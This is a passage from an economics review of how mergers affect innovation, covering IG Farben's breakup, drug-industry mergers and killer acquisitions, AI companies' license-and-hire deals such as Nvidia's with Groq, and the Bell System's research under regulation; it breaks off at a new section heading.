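Poege studied the breakup of IG Farben, which Germany's largest chemical companies had merged to form in 1925. The company went on to account for 16.5 percent of German inventors' chemical patents. It was essential to the Nazi war effort and complicit in the crimes at Auschwitz. In 1952 the Allies split it into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller companies, largely along the borders of their occupation zones. Because politics and geography determined the split, Poege can treat it as largely unrelated to which technologies were about to take off.

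IG Farben had filed its patents from its Frankfurt headquarters, so Poege used the locations of the inventors named on them to assign pre-war patents to the successor that would later own the nearest laboratory. Poege then estimated how far the breakup would have lowered the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from patents instead of sales, in each of 135 classes of chemical technology. The index would have fallen by about 1,200 points on average in the 33 most affected classes and by only 23 in the other 102.

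Patenting in the more and less affected classes moved in parallel until 1952 and then diverged. Poege estimates that a class whose index fell by 200 points had 77 percent more patents than a class with no fall, or about 36 more a year. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Poege's formula uses the logarithm of the fall, so it implies 28 percent more patents after a fall of only 10 points, a barely noticeable change in competition.

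The result held when Poege accounted for bombing, dismantled factories and the division of Germany. Average patent quality fell right after the breakup but recovered within a few years. Most of the increase came from German firms that had never been part of IG Farben. The successors also patented more than a comparison group built from the electronics industry, where the Allies left Siemens and AEG intact.

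Using old product catalogues, Poege found that working in the same technologies as IG Farben mattered more to a firm's later patenting than selling the same products. This suggests that IG Farben's successors did more research and that other chemical companies built on it. Such spillovers are usually an argument for merging, but here competition between the successors seems to have produced more knowledge for everyone to use.

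Creanza and Poege both found their largest effects in science-based technology, but Creanza found that consolidation helped innovation and Poege found that it hurt. The most plausible reason is that IG Farben already ran at least 25 laboratories side by side, so the breakup changed who owned them without making any of them too small to work. Both results fit the idea that consolidation helps until firms can afford serious research, after which it mainly removes rivals. Two episodes cannot prove this. Poege also warned in ProMarket that repeated breakups would probably discourage companies from investing and growing.

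### Buying companies for their patents

In *M&As, Innovation and Superstar Firms* (2025), Martinez Cillero and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre followed 8,314 listed companies around the world from 2008 to 2020 and compared firms before and after they bought companies with patents. These purchases raised the buyers' markups (the ratio of price to cost) by 2 percent on average. At that average, a product that cost $100 to make and sold for $125 would sell for $127.50. The effect was larger among the biggest research spenders, American firms and high-tech manufacturers.

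The markup would also rise if the price stayed at $125 and better technology cut the cost to about $98. A higher markup could therefore come from either market power or greater efficiency. Martinez Cillero and colleagues think market power is the more likely cause, because the acquired patents seem to limit what rivals can learn and make entry harder. If they are right, innovation outside the buyer could suffer, but the 2 percent measures profit margins, not how much anyone invented. Alezra and Berquier (2024), in *Being acquired and innovation*, provide more direct evidence on the acquired firms. They matched company records to patents and found that innovation often declined in these firms after the deal.

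### The argument that mergers help

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in its self-published article *Increased Market Concentration Does Not Equal Less Innovation* (2025) that antitrust officials have confused cause and effect. ITIF says that concentration may result from efficient firms outgrowing their rivals and that, as Schumpeter argued, large firms can pay for research that small ones cannot. It cites the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation as proof that breaking up concentrated industries for its own sake will not maximize innovation. It accepts Arrow's point that a monopolist with no close competitor has less incentive to innovate.

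The point about cause and effect is correct, but the inverted U supports ITIF's case much less. The curve relates patents to profit margins, not to concentration, and in the half of industries with higher margins, more competition was associated with more patents. Markets where officials worry about a merger are likely to be in that half.

Kulick and Card (2023), in *Mergers, Industries, and Innovation*, compared the number of large mergers reported to the government with research spending in 12 broad industries over 13 years. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, retained their employer, the consultancy NERA, to prepare the study. After controlling for lasting differences between industries and for nationwide trends, Kulick and Card found that each merger was associated with $299 million to $436 million more research spending in its industry over the following three to four years.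 Spending began to rise in the second year after the merger filing. The result held when they changed the sample, the weighting and the time lags.

Kulick and Card suggest several reasons. Start-ups may do more research in the hope of a buyout, investors may put more money into an industry where they can sell their stakes, and rivals may spend more to keep up with a stronger competitor. Li and Liu (2018), in *Can Mergers and Acquisitions Internalize Positive Externalities in Funding Innovation?*, add that a merger between an invention's producer and its users lets one company collect benefits that would otherwise be spread across industries.

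To examine causation, Kulick and Card used a Granger test and found that past mergers help predict research spending even after accounting for past research spending. But a promising new technology could produce the same pattern if it set off a rush of acquisitions first and larger research budgets two years later. Kulick and Card write that the relationship "cannot be said to be causal" and that a policy of allowing more mergers would not necessarily raise innovation.

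The estimate is also so large that it is hard to believe. The average industry in their data had 31 mergers and $26.5 billion of research spending a year. At $299 million to $436 million each, those mergers would account for $9 billion to $14 billion of that spending, or between a third and a half. Their spending data also cover American companies' research worldwide, so buying a foreign laboratory can raise the total without any new research. And because they count all large mergers, we can learn little from the estimate about mergers between rivals.

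### How large the effect is

These studies measure outcomes too different to average. For mergers between competitors, the cross-industry estimates above range from a 7 percent annual cut in the acquired firm's research spending to a 30 percent fall in patenting. Losses across a whole industry can be smaller, because rivals may take up some of the work. In Igami and Uetake's model of hard-disk makers, as Poege reports it, letting the industry merge down to a monopoly produced about 7 percent fewer innovations than blocking mergers once three firms remained, and 10 percent fewer than blocking them once six remained.

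A loss of around a tenth is therefore a reasonable first guess for an industry that consolidates from several capable research firms to one or two, but the uncertainty is wide in both directions. IG Farben's breakup suggests that keeping rival laboratories under one owner causes a much larger loss, while the merger wave around 1900 shows that consolidation can multiply invention when the firms were too small to do organized research.

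## Drug company mergers: fewer separate research programmes

Much of the evidence on mergers and research comes from drug companies, because outsiders can follow their projects one by one. Scientists screen thousands of compounds for activity against a disease and test the few promising ones in animals. Companies usually apply for a patent at that stage, before any person has taken the compound. Phase I trials then test its safety, mostly in small groups of healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test for early signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III trials are meant to prove the benefit in hundreds or thousands of them. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

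Patents, trial registers and approvals are dated, so researchers can see who owned a project and at what stage it stopped. Most projects fail. Comanor and Scherer (2012), in *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, cite an estimate that 21 percent of drugs entering Phase I win approval, and a later estimate is about 12 percent. At these rates, the number of separate attempts an industry makes should matter a great deal.

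### From two pipelines to one

When two drug companies merge, managers often close one of any two research programmes that target the same disease, since a second drug would take many of its customers from the first and need its own costly trials. In 2015 Novartis was buying GlaxoSmithKline's cancer drugs, some of which worked in the same way as two that Novartis was already testing against skin and ovarian cancer. The European Commission expected Novartis to abandon its own two drugs, so it approved the purchase only on condition that Novartis sold them, as Haucap and Stiebale recount.

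Closing programmes can also mean closing laboratories. After Glaxo bought Wellcome in the mid-1990s, it shut Wellcome's main British research site, which had 1,500 scientists and staff. Glaxo lost more talent than it had expected.

The merged company can then use the money it saves to fund the remaining programmes better, start new ones, pay off the debt from the deal or reward shareholders. Pfizer and Wyeth, which merged in 2009, had spent $11.3 billion on research between them in 2008. By 2011 the merged company was spending nearly 20 percent less. Merck bought Schering-Plough in 2009 and kept research spending roughly constant. In *Comments Submitted to the Federal Trade Commission* (FTC), Comanor and Scherer, both former directors of the agency's Bureau of Economics, had objected to both deals, warning that they would further slow drug innovation. The FTC let the deals proceed after the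 companies gave up a few overlapping products, such as treatments for pets and for nausea.

### What a lost attempt is worth

Suppose ten companies each run one programme against the same disease, and each programme has a 10 percent chance of producing a drug. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the chance of at least one drug is 65 percent. Now suppose mergers cut the number of programmes to seven. The chance that all seven fail is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, so the chance of at least one drug falls to 52 percent. To get back to 65 percent, each of the seven would need about a 14 percent chance of success.

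If the merged companies spend all their savings on the seven remaining programmes, each programme gets 43 percent more money, and the mergers break even only if its chance of success rises by 40 percent, almost in proportion to its budget. That is a lot to expect, because money can buy a better trial or a more careful choice of dose but can't make an ineffective compound work. If the companies keep half the savings, the seven programmes have only a 60 percent chance of producing a drug, even if each programme's chance of success rises in proportion to its budget.

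The loss is smaller if the programmes tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten rely on one theory of the disease, which has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. If the theory is right, each programme succeeds 20 percent of the time, so its overall chance is still 10 percent. Ten programmes then have a 45 percent chance of producing a drug, and seven have a 40 percent chance. Closing three lowers the chance by 5 percentage points instead of 13, because the extra programmes don't help if the theory is wrong.

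It therefore matters which programmes managers close. If seven of the ten rely on the shared theory and three on unrelated ideas, the chance of a drug is 56 percent. Closing three of the seven similar programmes lowers it to 49 percent, but closing the three unusual ones lowers it to 40 percent. Careful managers would close similar programmes, provided they can tell which ones share a hidden weakness. Experts can also misjudge an unusual approach. Comanor and Scherer note that Isaac Newton thought an accurate clock was an unpromising way to find a ship's longitude, yet a clock eventually won the British prize for solving the problem.

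Comanor and Scherer also calculated how many programmes a single company should run against one disease. They assumed that each Phase II attempt costs $50 million and has a 30 percent chance of success, that a success leads to $200 million of Phase III trials, and that the drug then earns a steady profit for 14 years. Under these assumptions, the company should run two parallel attempts if it expects the drug to earn $100 million a year, and fourteen if it expects $5 billion a year. By the same formula, it should run ten for a drug that earns $1 billion a year.

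Comanor and Scherer found few parallel research programmes at five leading American drug companies in 2009 and 2010. Only 12 of 83 Phase II trials and 15 of 79 Phase III trials were for a disease that the same company was also targeting with another drug. Eli Lilly, which had made no significant merger since 1989, had the highest shares, at 43 and 54 percent respectively. Comanor and Scherer suspect that cuts after mergers are one reason the other companies ran so few parallel programmes. They also suggest that companies may have had too few promising molecules or wrongly seen parallel attempts as waste. One company that avoided mergers is also weak evidence that mergers reduced the number of programmes.

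The count also shows that a merger between any two of the five companies would have given the merged company few overlapping Phase II trials to cut. The five were targeting 55 diseases at that stage, and only 12 of those had more than one company working on them. If large mergers greatly reduce research, most of the loss must come from earlier laboratory work or from general budget cuts.

### What happened after large mergers

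*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) examined 65 European drug mergers between 1991 and 2007. The study used the European Commission's case files to identify the merging firms' competitors, then compared both groups with similar companies unaffected by mergers. According to a later summary by Haucap and Stiebale, patenting fell within four years by more than 40 percent at the merging firms and by more than 25 percent at their rivals. Another account of the study gives a 30 percent fall in patents and a cut of around 20 percent in research spending, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. Patenting fell mainly in fields where the firms had overlapped before the merger.

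The decline among rivals is the more surprising result, since several merger models predict that outside firms will do more research. Haucap and colleagues show that in a research-intensive industry rivals may do less, because weaker competition gives them less to gain from a better product. If they are right, the calculation with ten programmes understates the harm, because it counts only programmes that the merging firms close. Or a field may have been running out of good ideas, which led some firms to merge and others to cut back. Matching companies on their past patents can't fully rule this out.

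Ornaghi (2009), in *Mergers and innovation in big pharma*, compared the companies in 27 mergers between the largest drug makers from 1988 to 2004 with companies that did not merge. In the three years after a merger, the merged companies' patents fell by 10 to 20 percent and their research spending by 5 to 10 percent. Because patents fell more than spending, the companies also got fewer patents for each research dollar.

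An earlier version of the study, Ornaghi's *Mergers and Innovation*, used citations between patents to look for the reasons. Patents that built on both companies' earlier work were not unusually important, as they should have been if the companies had learned from each other. Other drug makers also built less on patents in areas where both merging companies had been active, which suggests that the mergers discouraged rivals. Results were worst when the merging companies' technologies were most alike, but buyers tended to choose partners with similar technologies.

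Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson reached a milder conclusion in *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries*. They studied 383 firms and found that large companies tended to merge when their patents were about to expire and they had few new drugs to replace them. Allowing for this removed the clear gap in research spending. The Merck Company Foundation helped fund the work, but the method is sound, and these problems before merging probably explain part of the fall in spending that simpler comparisons find. They are less likely to explain the fall in patents, because Ornaghi also compared merged companies with others that had been similarly likely to merge and still found that the merged ones did worse.

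There is much less evidence that mergers reduce the number of new drugs. Comanor and Scherer describe a 2009 study by Bernard Munos, an economist at Eli Lilly, who found that companies' new drug approvals grew at a steady pace whether or not they had merged. Approvals at large companies did not rise after major mergers and may have fallen slightly, while approvals at small companies rose modestly. Many of the lost patents might never have led to drugs. The long delay between discovery and approval also makes it hard to judge a merger's effect from approvals counted soon afterwards.

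Comanor and Scherer think mergers helped cause the industry's long slowdown, but mergers can explain only a small part of it. From 1970 to 2010, drug companies' research spending rose about 7 percent a year after inflation, or roughly fifteenfold in total, while the number of new drugs approved each year grew only slightly. New drugs per dollar of research therefore fell more than tenfold. Even if mergers had permanently reduced the number of new drugs by a quarter, that would account for little of the fall.

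### Scientists who leave and drugs that launch

Two recent studies appear to disagree sharply. *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) uses European patents to follow the careers of more than 300,000 inventors and examines 513 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. Inventors at acquired companies were 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to stop patenting after the acquisition and 12 to 19 points more likely to move to another employer. Those who stopped would each have been expected to earn about two more patents, or over 30 percent of their career output. Those who moved earned about two fewer patents than similar scientists at firms that had not been bought. Those who stayed earned nearly one fewer, though the loss was small for those who worked with the buyer's scientists.

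The most productive inventors also became more likely to leave or stop patenting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers keep the best people and cut weak projects. Ornaghi and Cassi do not say whether managers meant to end competing research or integrated the companies badly. Some inventors who stopped patenting may have retired or moved to work that produces no patents. The study leaves out the buyers' own scientists, so it can't show whether gains among them offset the losses.

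Economists at the consultancy Cornerstone Research reviewed the earlier literature on mergers and called their effect on innovation unclear (Cattivelli, Cojoc and colleagues, 2024). In *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025), also at Cornerstone, studied 33,099 drug projects begun between 1995 and 2024, of which 1,144 changed owners through an acquisition during development. Of the acquired projects, 7.7 percent launched in the United States, compared with 3.9 percent of the others. Adjusting for differences between the projects and companies reduced the gap from 3.8 percentage points to 2.0. Acquired projects were also more likely to become drugs that the FDA had marked for faster review because they might meet an unmet need or clearly improve on existing treatments.

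Buyers choose which drugs to acquire, which may explain much of the remaining gap. A drug that has reached Phase II is about 1.7 times as likely to win approval as one entering Phase I. Al-Chanati and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences, but buyers see unpublished trial results, which no adjustment can fully account for. The study still shows that acquired projects are not routinely discontinued.

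The two studies are compatible, because Ornaghi and Cassi measured discovery, while Al-Chanati and colleagues followed projects that already existed. A large company could take an acquired drug through trials successfully while losing the scientists who would have found the next one. Three-quarters of the acquired projects in Al-Chanati and colleagues' data began at companies that had never launched a drug, so the study is weak evidence about mergers between two very large companies. Ornaghi and Cassi found similar departures of scientists after large and small deals, so small acquisitions can do harm too.

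### The case for merging

Defenders of drug mergers argue that large companies do research more efficiently. By one estimate, a Phase III trial costs about $255 million on average in 2013 dollars, ten times as much as a Phase I trial. Running trials for many diseases may also teach a company lessons it can use in all of them. Comanor and Scherer cite work by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson on ten drug companies between 1960 and 1990. Companies with more projects had a higher success rate per project, but companies that simply spent more did not. In related work, Henderson found that patents per programme peaked when a company had six to eight programmes and were about half as high at 20. These results support growth by small companies, but not mergers between companies that already run a dozen or more projects.

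Size can also protect a company against bad luck. The most valuable tenth of new drugs earned 55 percent of all returns in one sample that Comanor and Scherer cite, so a company with few projects may well miss all the big successes. They simulated this by choosing projects at random and found that even when research was costly, companies did best with about 20 projects. But pooling two companies' projects makes profits steadier without making any project more likely to succeed. It speeds up discovery only if the merged company uses that security to take on research that neither would have risked alone.

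Mergers are also defended as a way to rescue companies that have run out of new drugs. Danzon and colleagues confirm that large companies often merge for this reason, but Ornaghi notes that in their data, the value, sales and staff of large companies that merged changed about as much as those of comparable companies that did not. A merger may help a company for a while by cutting costs and adding products to sell, but there is little sign that it restores the company's ability to discover drugs.

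The argument about small biotechnology companies has much better support. Research cited by Al-Chanati and colleagues found that by the late 2010s start-ups originated around 70 percent of the drugs in development in the United States. Another study they cite found that small biotechnology companies originated 46 percent of new kinds of cancer drug, while large companies originated 14 percent on their own but helped launch 76 percent. Between 2005 and 2015, about 55 percent of biotechnology start-ups funded by venture capital shut down, 24 percent were bought and 21 percent sold shares to the public. Acquisitions therefore made up more than half of the successful exits.

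Investors may fund a start-up because they hope it will be sold, although Lefouili and Madio report that models give conflicting results on the overall effect on innovation. Working with a large company can also help a start-up before any sale. According to NBER's *Research Summary* (2006), small companies accepted lower payments in their first deal with an experienced drug maker, but investors valued them much more highly afterwards.

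Al-Chanati and colleagues also compared 435 projects that passed from small companies to large ones with 424 that passed from one small company to another. They counted a company as large if it had launched at least one drug. Projects bought by large companies were more likely to launch, especially the novel ones. Large buyers may have picked better projects, but the result also fits the view that they bring money and experience small companies lack. A 2008 study by Henry Grabowski and Margaret Kyle also found long-run gains from drug acquisitions, which Haucap and Stiebale attribute to relatively small firms.

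But if small companies need buyers, mergers between buyers leave them worse off. Suppose each large drug company has a 20 percent chance of taking on a risky new drug. With ten such companies, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will accept it. With six, the chance falls to 74 percent. Comanor and Scherer make this argument without the numbers, and warn that the industry may lose new drugs as the companies able to fund them merge.

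Small companies can also stay independent and license a drug, sell shares or hire a contractor to run trials. By 2012 one such contractor, Quintiles, had provided $2.4 billion in financing to other companies. These options make selling to a large company less necessary, but they do not strengthen the case for large companies to buy each other. The evidence supports letting large drug companies buy small ones that lack the means to finish their trials, unless the buyer wants to end the project.

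## Buying a rival's project to end it

Some buyers do want to end the project. Questcor, a drug company, had the only American product of its kind for infantile spasms, a rare and serious condition. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and never developed it. The FTC later argued that the purchase had stopped a challenge to Questcor's monopoly. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) worked out in *Killer Acquisitions* when such purchases are profitable, then looked for the pattern across the drug industry.

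### Why a company pays for a project it will not finish

In their model, a start-up owns one unfinished drug that would compete with an incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent earns $100 million from its own drug. If the start-up succeeds on its own, it earns $60 million and the incumbent's profit falls to $30 million. If the incumbent owned both drugs, it would earn $130 million. Finishing the new drug costs $20 million and has a 50 percent chance of success.

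The founders expect to make 0.5 × 60 − 20, or $10 million, so they would continue. Because of the replacement effect, success would add only $30 million to the incumbent's profit, so the incumbent would expect to lose $5 million by finishing the drug. But if the start-up stays independent, the incumbent has a 50% chance of losing $70 million, for an expected loss of $35 million. It can therefore pay the founders anything between $10 million and $35 million, abandon the drug and still profit.

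The outcome depends on the cost of finishing the drug. Below $15 million the incumbent would finish it too, and above $30 million even the founders would give up. The incumbent's skill also matters, but it has to be much greater than the founders'. The incumbent would still drop the drug if its chance of success were 60 percent, and would continue only if that chance were above two-thirds.

The incumbent has less incentive to end the project when it already has competitors, because the new drug would take sales from them too. If only $6 million of the new drug's $60 million came out of the buyer's own profit, the buyer would expect to gain $7 million by finishing it. The incentive also weakens when the old drug's patent is close to expiry, because once cheap copies have eliminated the old drug's profit, the new drug can't reduce it further.

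### Following the projects

Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Their database tracks each project even if its owner changes, so they could compare the same project before and after a sale. Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers looked for signs of activity, such as a new patent application or a newly registered trial. About 22 percent of the projects changed hands when another company bought their originator.

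A purchase counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same disease that worked by the same biological mechanism. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects met this definition. Before the sale, overlapping projects and other acquired projects had developed at similar rates. In a typical year after the sale, 13.4 percent of the overlapping projects showed some activity, compared with 17.5 percent of the others. Their rate was 23.4 percent lower, but this estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 2 percent to 45 percent.

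The buyers seem to have ended projects instead of slowing them. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no further activity, and those that survived advanced about as often as other acquired projects. The gap was concentrated in markets with few existing drugs, as the model predicts. Development also fell less when the buyer's patent had less than five years left, but this result comes from a small sample and disappears in one of the two versions of the test.

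The best evidence that buyers intend to end rival projects comes from deals near the size limit for merger review in the United States. Purchases of small drug companies usually escaped advance review if they fell below about $200 million, a limit adjusted each year. Cunningham and colleagues found that purchases clustered just under the limit when the buyer had an overlapping drug, but not otherwise. Of the drugs in deals up to 5 percent below the limit, 1.8 percent reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent in deals up to 5 percent above it. There was no such gap around an invented limit of $150 million. A buyer that meant to develop an overlapping drug might also prefer to avoid a review, but that wouldn't explain why so few of the drugs were launched.

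### What the industry loses

The number of killer acquisitions is an inference, because nobody observed the buyers' motives. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that overlapping purchases were either killer acquisitions, which always ended the project, or ordinary ones, after which projects continued at the usual rate of 17.5 percent. The average for overlapping purchases was 13.4 percent, which implies that 23.4 percent of them were killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7 percent of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions made up 5.3 percent. The estimate rises to 7.4 percent if the benchmark is instead the 19.9 percent rate for projects that nobody bought. Both estimates would be too low if owning a similar drug normally helps a company develop a new one.

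Cunningham and colleagues estimate that if the overlapping projects had all stayed independent and continued at the 19.9 percent rate, there would have been 4.3 percent more active projects, or about 13 more a year. That estimate assumes that more than half of all drug projects are acquired. If the share is 22 percent, as in their main sample, the gain falls to about 1.8 percent, or five projects a year, and their estimate of killer acquisitions falls from 46–63 a year to 19–27.

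Even 13 projects a year would give patients roughly one extra drug annually if one in ten succeeded, compared with the several dozen that the FDA typically approves. The lost drugs would also work by the same mechanism as one already on sale. Some might have been much better, but the main benefit of many would have been lower prices, so ending these projects probably harms patients more than it slows frontier progress.

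The prospect of a sale can also change what founders work on. In the worked example, any price above $10 million is an extra reward for threatening the incumbent. This encourages start-ups, but it also favours near-copies of successful drugs over new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues could not say whether the overall effect on innovation was good or bad.

### Innocent explanations and objections

The gap was larger when the start-up had only one project, so it probably does not come from buyers keeping only the best of several. Overlapping purchases cost about as much as others, so buyers were not picking up failing projects cheaply. Buyers' later drugs were no closer chemically to the acquired ones than their earlier drugs had been, which suggests they were not buying the technology to use it. Hiring the scientists also seems an unlikely motive, since only 22 percent of the acquired companies'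 inventors joined the buyer, and those who did produced about 30 percent fewer patents afterwards.

The consultancy Economists Incorporated, in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, objects that the definition of overlap is a poor guide to competition. Two antidepressants with different mechanisms may compete closely, while a pill and an injection with the same mechanism may not. Leaving out rivals with different mechanisms probably hides some killer acquisitions. When Cunningham and colleagues separated out drugs for the same disease with different mechanisms, the remaining acquired projects no longer showed a clear decline in development.

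Economists Incorporated also suggests that a company with a similar drug may recognise a hopeless project sooner. The test on single-drug companies doesn't rule this out, since an expert can spot a bad drug whether a company has one or ten. But better judgement alone would not explain why the gap was concentrated in markets with few competitors, or why the purchases clustered below a legal limit. Routine dropping of weak projects may account for part of the 23.4 percent, but probably not all of it.

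Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post evaluation*, looked for killer acquisitions deal by deal for the European Commission. Of the 3,193 drug deals from 2014 to 2018 on which they had enough information, 240 involved parties with closely competing projects. At least one competing project stopped after 183 of those 240 deals. They set aside deals where the records pointed to a technical or safety reason for stopping, or where the drug turned out to be still in development, which left 89 that deserved further scrutiny. Public information was too limited to show whether these were killer acquisitions, so deciding that would require the companies' internal documents.

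The 89 deals amount to about 18 a year, and most were licences or research agreements. Only 3.4 a year were mergers or acquisitions, far below the 46 to 63 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one purchase can include several projects, and Buccirossi and colleagues left out drugs not yet tested in people. Even so, the lower count makes the higher estimate hard to accept. The large share of licences and research agreements also suggests that looking only at purchases of whole companies misses many relevant deals.

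### Software companies usually absorb what they buy

There is much less evidence from other industries. In 2009 the FTC challenged Thoratec's plan to buy HeartWare. Thoratec had a US monopoly on a type of implanted heart pump, and HeartWare was testing a rival pump. In software, Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers stopped offering most of the products under their original names, but generally did so to build the technology or the team into their own services. Only one purchase looked like a possible killer acquisition.

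Cunningham and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the difference. A drug's patents cover a particular molecule, which has little use if the project ends, whereas software start-ups are often valued mainly for their staff, who can move to another product.

Absorbing a start-up can still slow progress if the buyer would otherwise have built a competing product itself. Gregory Crawford, Tommaso Valletti and Cristina Caffarra call this a reverse killer acquisition, because the project that ends is the buyer's own. Other economists have argued that after a technology giant buys a start-up, investors become reluctant to fund others like it. But Luís Cabral has warned that tighter merger rules could also discourage founders.

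### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Large AI companies have also taken over start-ups' teams and technology without buying the companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, which had built its own AI models and a chatbot called Pi. The hires included two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid Inflection for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and a promise not to sue over the hiring.

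Microsoft already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot. Pi stayed with Inflection, which turned to selling AI to businesses and, five months after the deal, announced a cap on how much free users could chat with Pi. Inflection's former staff worked on Copilot. Inflection had largely stopped trying to build its own consumer product, but nearly everyone who knew how to build it was still doing similar work. The drug companies in Cunningham and colleagues' study kept far fewer of the inventors from the companies they bought.

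Microsoft told the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, that the Inflection employees it hired had each chosen to change jobs and that Inflection still owned its products. The regulator disagreed that this put the deal outside merger law. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains that AI technology soon goes out of date without people to develop it, so acquiring a team with its know-how can amount to acquiring a business.

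The regulator nonetheless cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot use, its growth had not lasted, and competitors could easily copy the features it was developing. In its assessment, the regulator had counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, which made the test stricter for Microsoft. In March 2025 it closed its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) after deciding that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

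Groq was a more serious rival to its buyer, Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. The deal was worth $17 billion according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), and $20 billion according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026).

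Groq still exists, but it lost its founder and senior engineers and has been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) cites reports that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some inference, that the talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and that OpenAI then agreed to buy more chips from Nvidia. If so, at least one large customer lost an alternative supplier. The effect on the technology is less clear. Nvidia would have had little need to hire Groq's designers if it only wanted to shelve their work, but those designers no longer have a reason to outdo Nvidia.

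The US Justice Department began investigating soon after the announcement, and by September 2026 it had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a merger review. Reuters, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia says the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers.

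Nvidia's strongest legal point is that the licence is non-exclusive, so it has not taken control of Groq and other companies can license the same designs. By the UK regulator's reasoning about Inflection, however, a licence is worth much less without the engineers who can improve the technology. Nvidia made a similar deal with Poolside, paying $6 billion to license its system for building AI models and hiring 109 of its staff, so the argument may matter beyond Groq.

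In a 2026 letter, US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the Justice Department and the FTC to scrutinise such deals and to block or reverse any that break antitrust law. The Next Web notes that EU merger rules may not cover a licence followed by hiring, since neither step alone transfers control of a company. Buccirossi and colleagues had already found a similar gap in the drug industry, and proposed a register of deals so that officials would at least know about licences that fall outside merger rules.

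## The Bell System: one firm's control over inventions and the network

A company that controls the only route to customers can discourage rival projects without buying them. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) had such control over most American telephone service until 1984. It also owned Bell Labs, probably the most productive industrial laboratory of its time.

### How telephone users paid for Bell Labs

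AT&T was the parent company of the Bell System. Its operating companies ran local telephone networks, its Long Lines division carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 the Bell System owned or controlled 98 percent of long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. The operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment.

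Regulators let AT&T recover its costs and earn a set return on the capital it had invested. For example, a telephone company with $10 billion invested, an allowed return of 7 percent and running costs of $3 billion a year could collect $3.7 billion a year from customers. If it spent another $50 million a year on research and the regulator accepted the expense, it could collect $3.75 billion. The research would cost shareholders nothing and add a dollar a year to the bill for each of 50 million telephones.

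An ordinary firm would have to weigh that $50 million against profits that might be twenty years away. AT&T mostly didn't have to, and its customers had no alternative. The Bell System spent a steady 2 to 3 percent of its revenue on research from 1966 to 1982. In 1974, that was between $2.9 billion and $4.4 billion in 2020 dollars. Bell Labs had already grown from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965 as the telephone business expanded.

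Regulation also weakened the reward for success. If an invention cut costs by $100 million a year, AT&T would keep the saving only until the next rate review, when the regulator would lower rates by about as much. AT&T could fund slow, uncertain research, but it had little reason to hurry the results into use.

AT&T also had an unusually wide range of uses for its scientists' discoveries. When it founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which branch of science would improve the telephone, so the laboratory planned research in fields ranging from metallurgy and acoustics to psychology. A small manufacturer that paid for a discovery about crystals might have seen other firms profit from it, but a company that made cables, amplifiers and switches had a better chance of using it. Even AT&T could use only some of its inventions. In 1934 a federal investigation found that it owned or controlled 9,255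 patents and was using 4,225 of them.

Telephone users and the U.S. government both paid for this research. Bell Labs worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War, including radar, and later ran one of the main American nuclear weapons laboratories.

### What the money bought

A telephone network needs devices that amplify electrical signals and switch them on and off. In the 1940s it used vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out. In 1947 John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley at Bell Labs invented the transistor, which does the same jobs with a small piece of semiconductor, a material whose conductivity engineers can control. Transistors made pocket radios possible, and a modern computer chip contains billions of them.

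Bell Labs was well placed to invent the transistor. In 1950 it employed about 1 percent of all American scientists and engineers, including four future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics. But it is hard to say how much the monopoly's money sped up the invention. In 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working in Paris, independently built a very similar device, so without Bell Labs the transistor might have come only a year or two later.

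### Keeping other companies' equipment off the network

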